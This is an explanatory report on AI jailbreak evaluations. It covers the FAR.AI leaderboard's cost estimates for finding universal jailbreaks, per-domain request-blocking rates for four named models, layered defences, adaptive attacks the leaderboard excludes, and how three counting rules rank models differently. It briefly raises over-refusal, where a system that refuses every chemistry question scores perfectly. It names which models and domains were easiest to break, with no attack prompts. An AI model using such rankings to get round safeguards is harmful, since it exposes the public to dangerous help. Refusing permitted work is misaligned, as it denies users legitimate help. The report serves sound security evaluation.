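This gives a cost of $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found nothing on either model. Without the quick check on eight requests, the ranges rise to $719 to $954 for Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. Grok was cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini under every setting the researchers tried.

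The order of the domains is less stable. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average but the most expensive of the four by the second estimate, possibly because of the discount for near-duplicates. The comparison between models seems more reliable than any single price.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers could only estimate a minimum cost, about $14,200. They reasoned from the statistics above that if universal jailbreaks make up no more than about 0.3% of the combinations, an attacker would have to test hundreds before finding one.

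This minimum is less certain than its precision makes it seem. It is the same for both models and all five domains, with or without the quick check. But by the researchers' formula, the quick check should greatly shorten a long search, since a failed combination would take eight tries instead of 103. The minimum for an efficient attacker could therefore be considerably lower.

These prices exclude the cost of building the toolkit, the attacker's time and the risk of losing an account. FAR.AI says they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with its own tools, not what anyone would pay for one on a market.

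### Layers of defence

A commercial model usually has several defences. Xu and colleagues sort them by where they act: filters on the user's message, safety instructions in the system prompt, training of the model, monitoring while it writes, and filters on the finished reply. Timm and colleagues recommend combining defences because each can catch attacks that another misses.

The benefit depends on how different the layers are. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but up to 10% do when the same disguise fools both. At 10%, the second filter adds nothing. This is a reason to combine text filters with monitors of the model's reasoning or internal activations, since an attack that evades one may not evade the others.

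FAR.AI's tests give limited evidence about one layer of defense. The table shows how often each company's system blocked the plain technical requests before the model began to write.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 81% | 20% | 6% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
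| Grok 4.5 | 39% | 81% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Biology is the only domain where all four systems blocked most requests, and the only one where random search found no universal jailbreak on any model. This suggests that blocking helps, and that Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, could protect other domains in the same way.

But blocking plain requests is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent universal jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol's system let through nearly all the chemical requests, yet no attack was universal in that domain, so the model's own training or some later check must have stopped the attacks. Grok's system blocked 39% of the chemical requests and still had universal jailbreaks in that domain, presumably because the attacks disguised the request.

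The leaderboard also doesn't measure how often these defences block harmless requests. All its test goals are harmful, so a system that refused every question about chemistry would get a perfect score in that domain. JailbreakBench's harmless requests would reveal this over-refusal, and someone choosing between products would want to see results for both kinds of request.

Timm and colleagues think the strongest systems did well because of more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers to ChatGPT Agent that July. The weaker models failed against known techniques that have published defences.

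FAR.AI turned this into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of the 67 techniques, alone or combined, can reliably get the model to give practical help with the five kinds of threat. A model that fails lacks protection that competitors already provide. Passing shows much less about a model's security than failing does, so FAR.AI calls the leaderboard a floor.

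### Attacks the leaderboard leaves out

Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, which they call dynamic, because running a separate search for every goal would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can work especially well against the most robust models. Their definition of static attacks includes prompts that another model rewrites once without seeing the target's reply, and conversations with scripted follow-ups.

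Excluding adaptive attacks matters a great deal for the two models that scored zero, but little for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, since static attacks were enough to break them. In the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence's tests, which included Fable 5, most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive. FAR.AI also left out Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which had beaten an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers. The $14,200 minimum applies only to someone searching at random through FAR.AI's combinations.

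Other evidence from the same summer also suggests caution about the zeros. In June, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) concluded that sustained automated attacks could still reliably break even the most heavily tested models. Five days after the leaderboard's launch, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, and Rich Barton-Cooper wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) that developers' safeguards were not robust and that researchers consistently found ways around them. They added that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

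AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June after the problem had been addressed. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. Its result of zero therefore applies to the repaired system, and a test of Fable 5 a month earlier could have had a different result.

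Expert time is another measure of how hard a universal jailbreak is to find, and it does cover adaptive work, because people learn from each failed attempt. *State of Jailbreaks* describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information over the many exchanges that a dangerous project would need. It reports that finding one for a single model took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harms, a 30-fold difference. This fits FAR.AI's finding that companies protect best against biological misuse.

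However, hours are difficult to compare between studies because they depend on who does the work and what tools they already have. A team that has broken one version of a system will probably break the next one faster. A single figure, such as the 30 hours spent finding the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's bounty programme, also leaves out the time participants spent without finding another.

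### The same results under three counting rules

These evaluations could rank different models as most secure even if they all used the same attacks, goals and judge. For example, each might run the same ten attacks on the same three models, with 100 goals that every model refuses when asked plainly.

| | What the attacks reach | Average success rate | Universal jailbreaks | Goals reached by any attack |
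|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | One attack reaches 80 goals, the others none | 8% | 1 | 80% |
| Model D | Each attack reaches a different 10 goals | 10% | 0 | 100% |
| Model E | Every attack reaches the same 50 goals | 50% | 0 | 50% |

MLCommons' method would rank model C first, because its score falls by only eight points under attack. FAR.AI's method would rank C last, because it is the only model with a universal jailbreak, and would rank D and E equally. Counting the goals that at least one attack can reach puts E first and D last.

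Each answer is right for a different purpose. A company can use the average fall to track whether its own model is improving against a fixed set of attacks. But the average fall is a poor measure of the risk from a determined attacker, who would use the one attack that works on model C.

The count of universal jailbreaks suits a government worried about someone who needs dozens of correct answers to carry out a biological attack, or about a working method spreading online. It would not reflect the danger model D poses when someone has only one harmful request, because that person could get an answer every time by trying all ten attacks.

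This table doesn't contain enough data to calculate Security Cube's extra measures. Stability requires repeated runs of each attack, and transferability requires attacks developed on one model and tried on another. Either could change the assessment of model C. If the one strong attack against C worked by luck and failed on the next run, or if the company could block it with a simple patch, C might be the most secure of the three.
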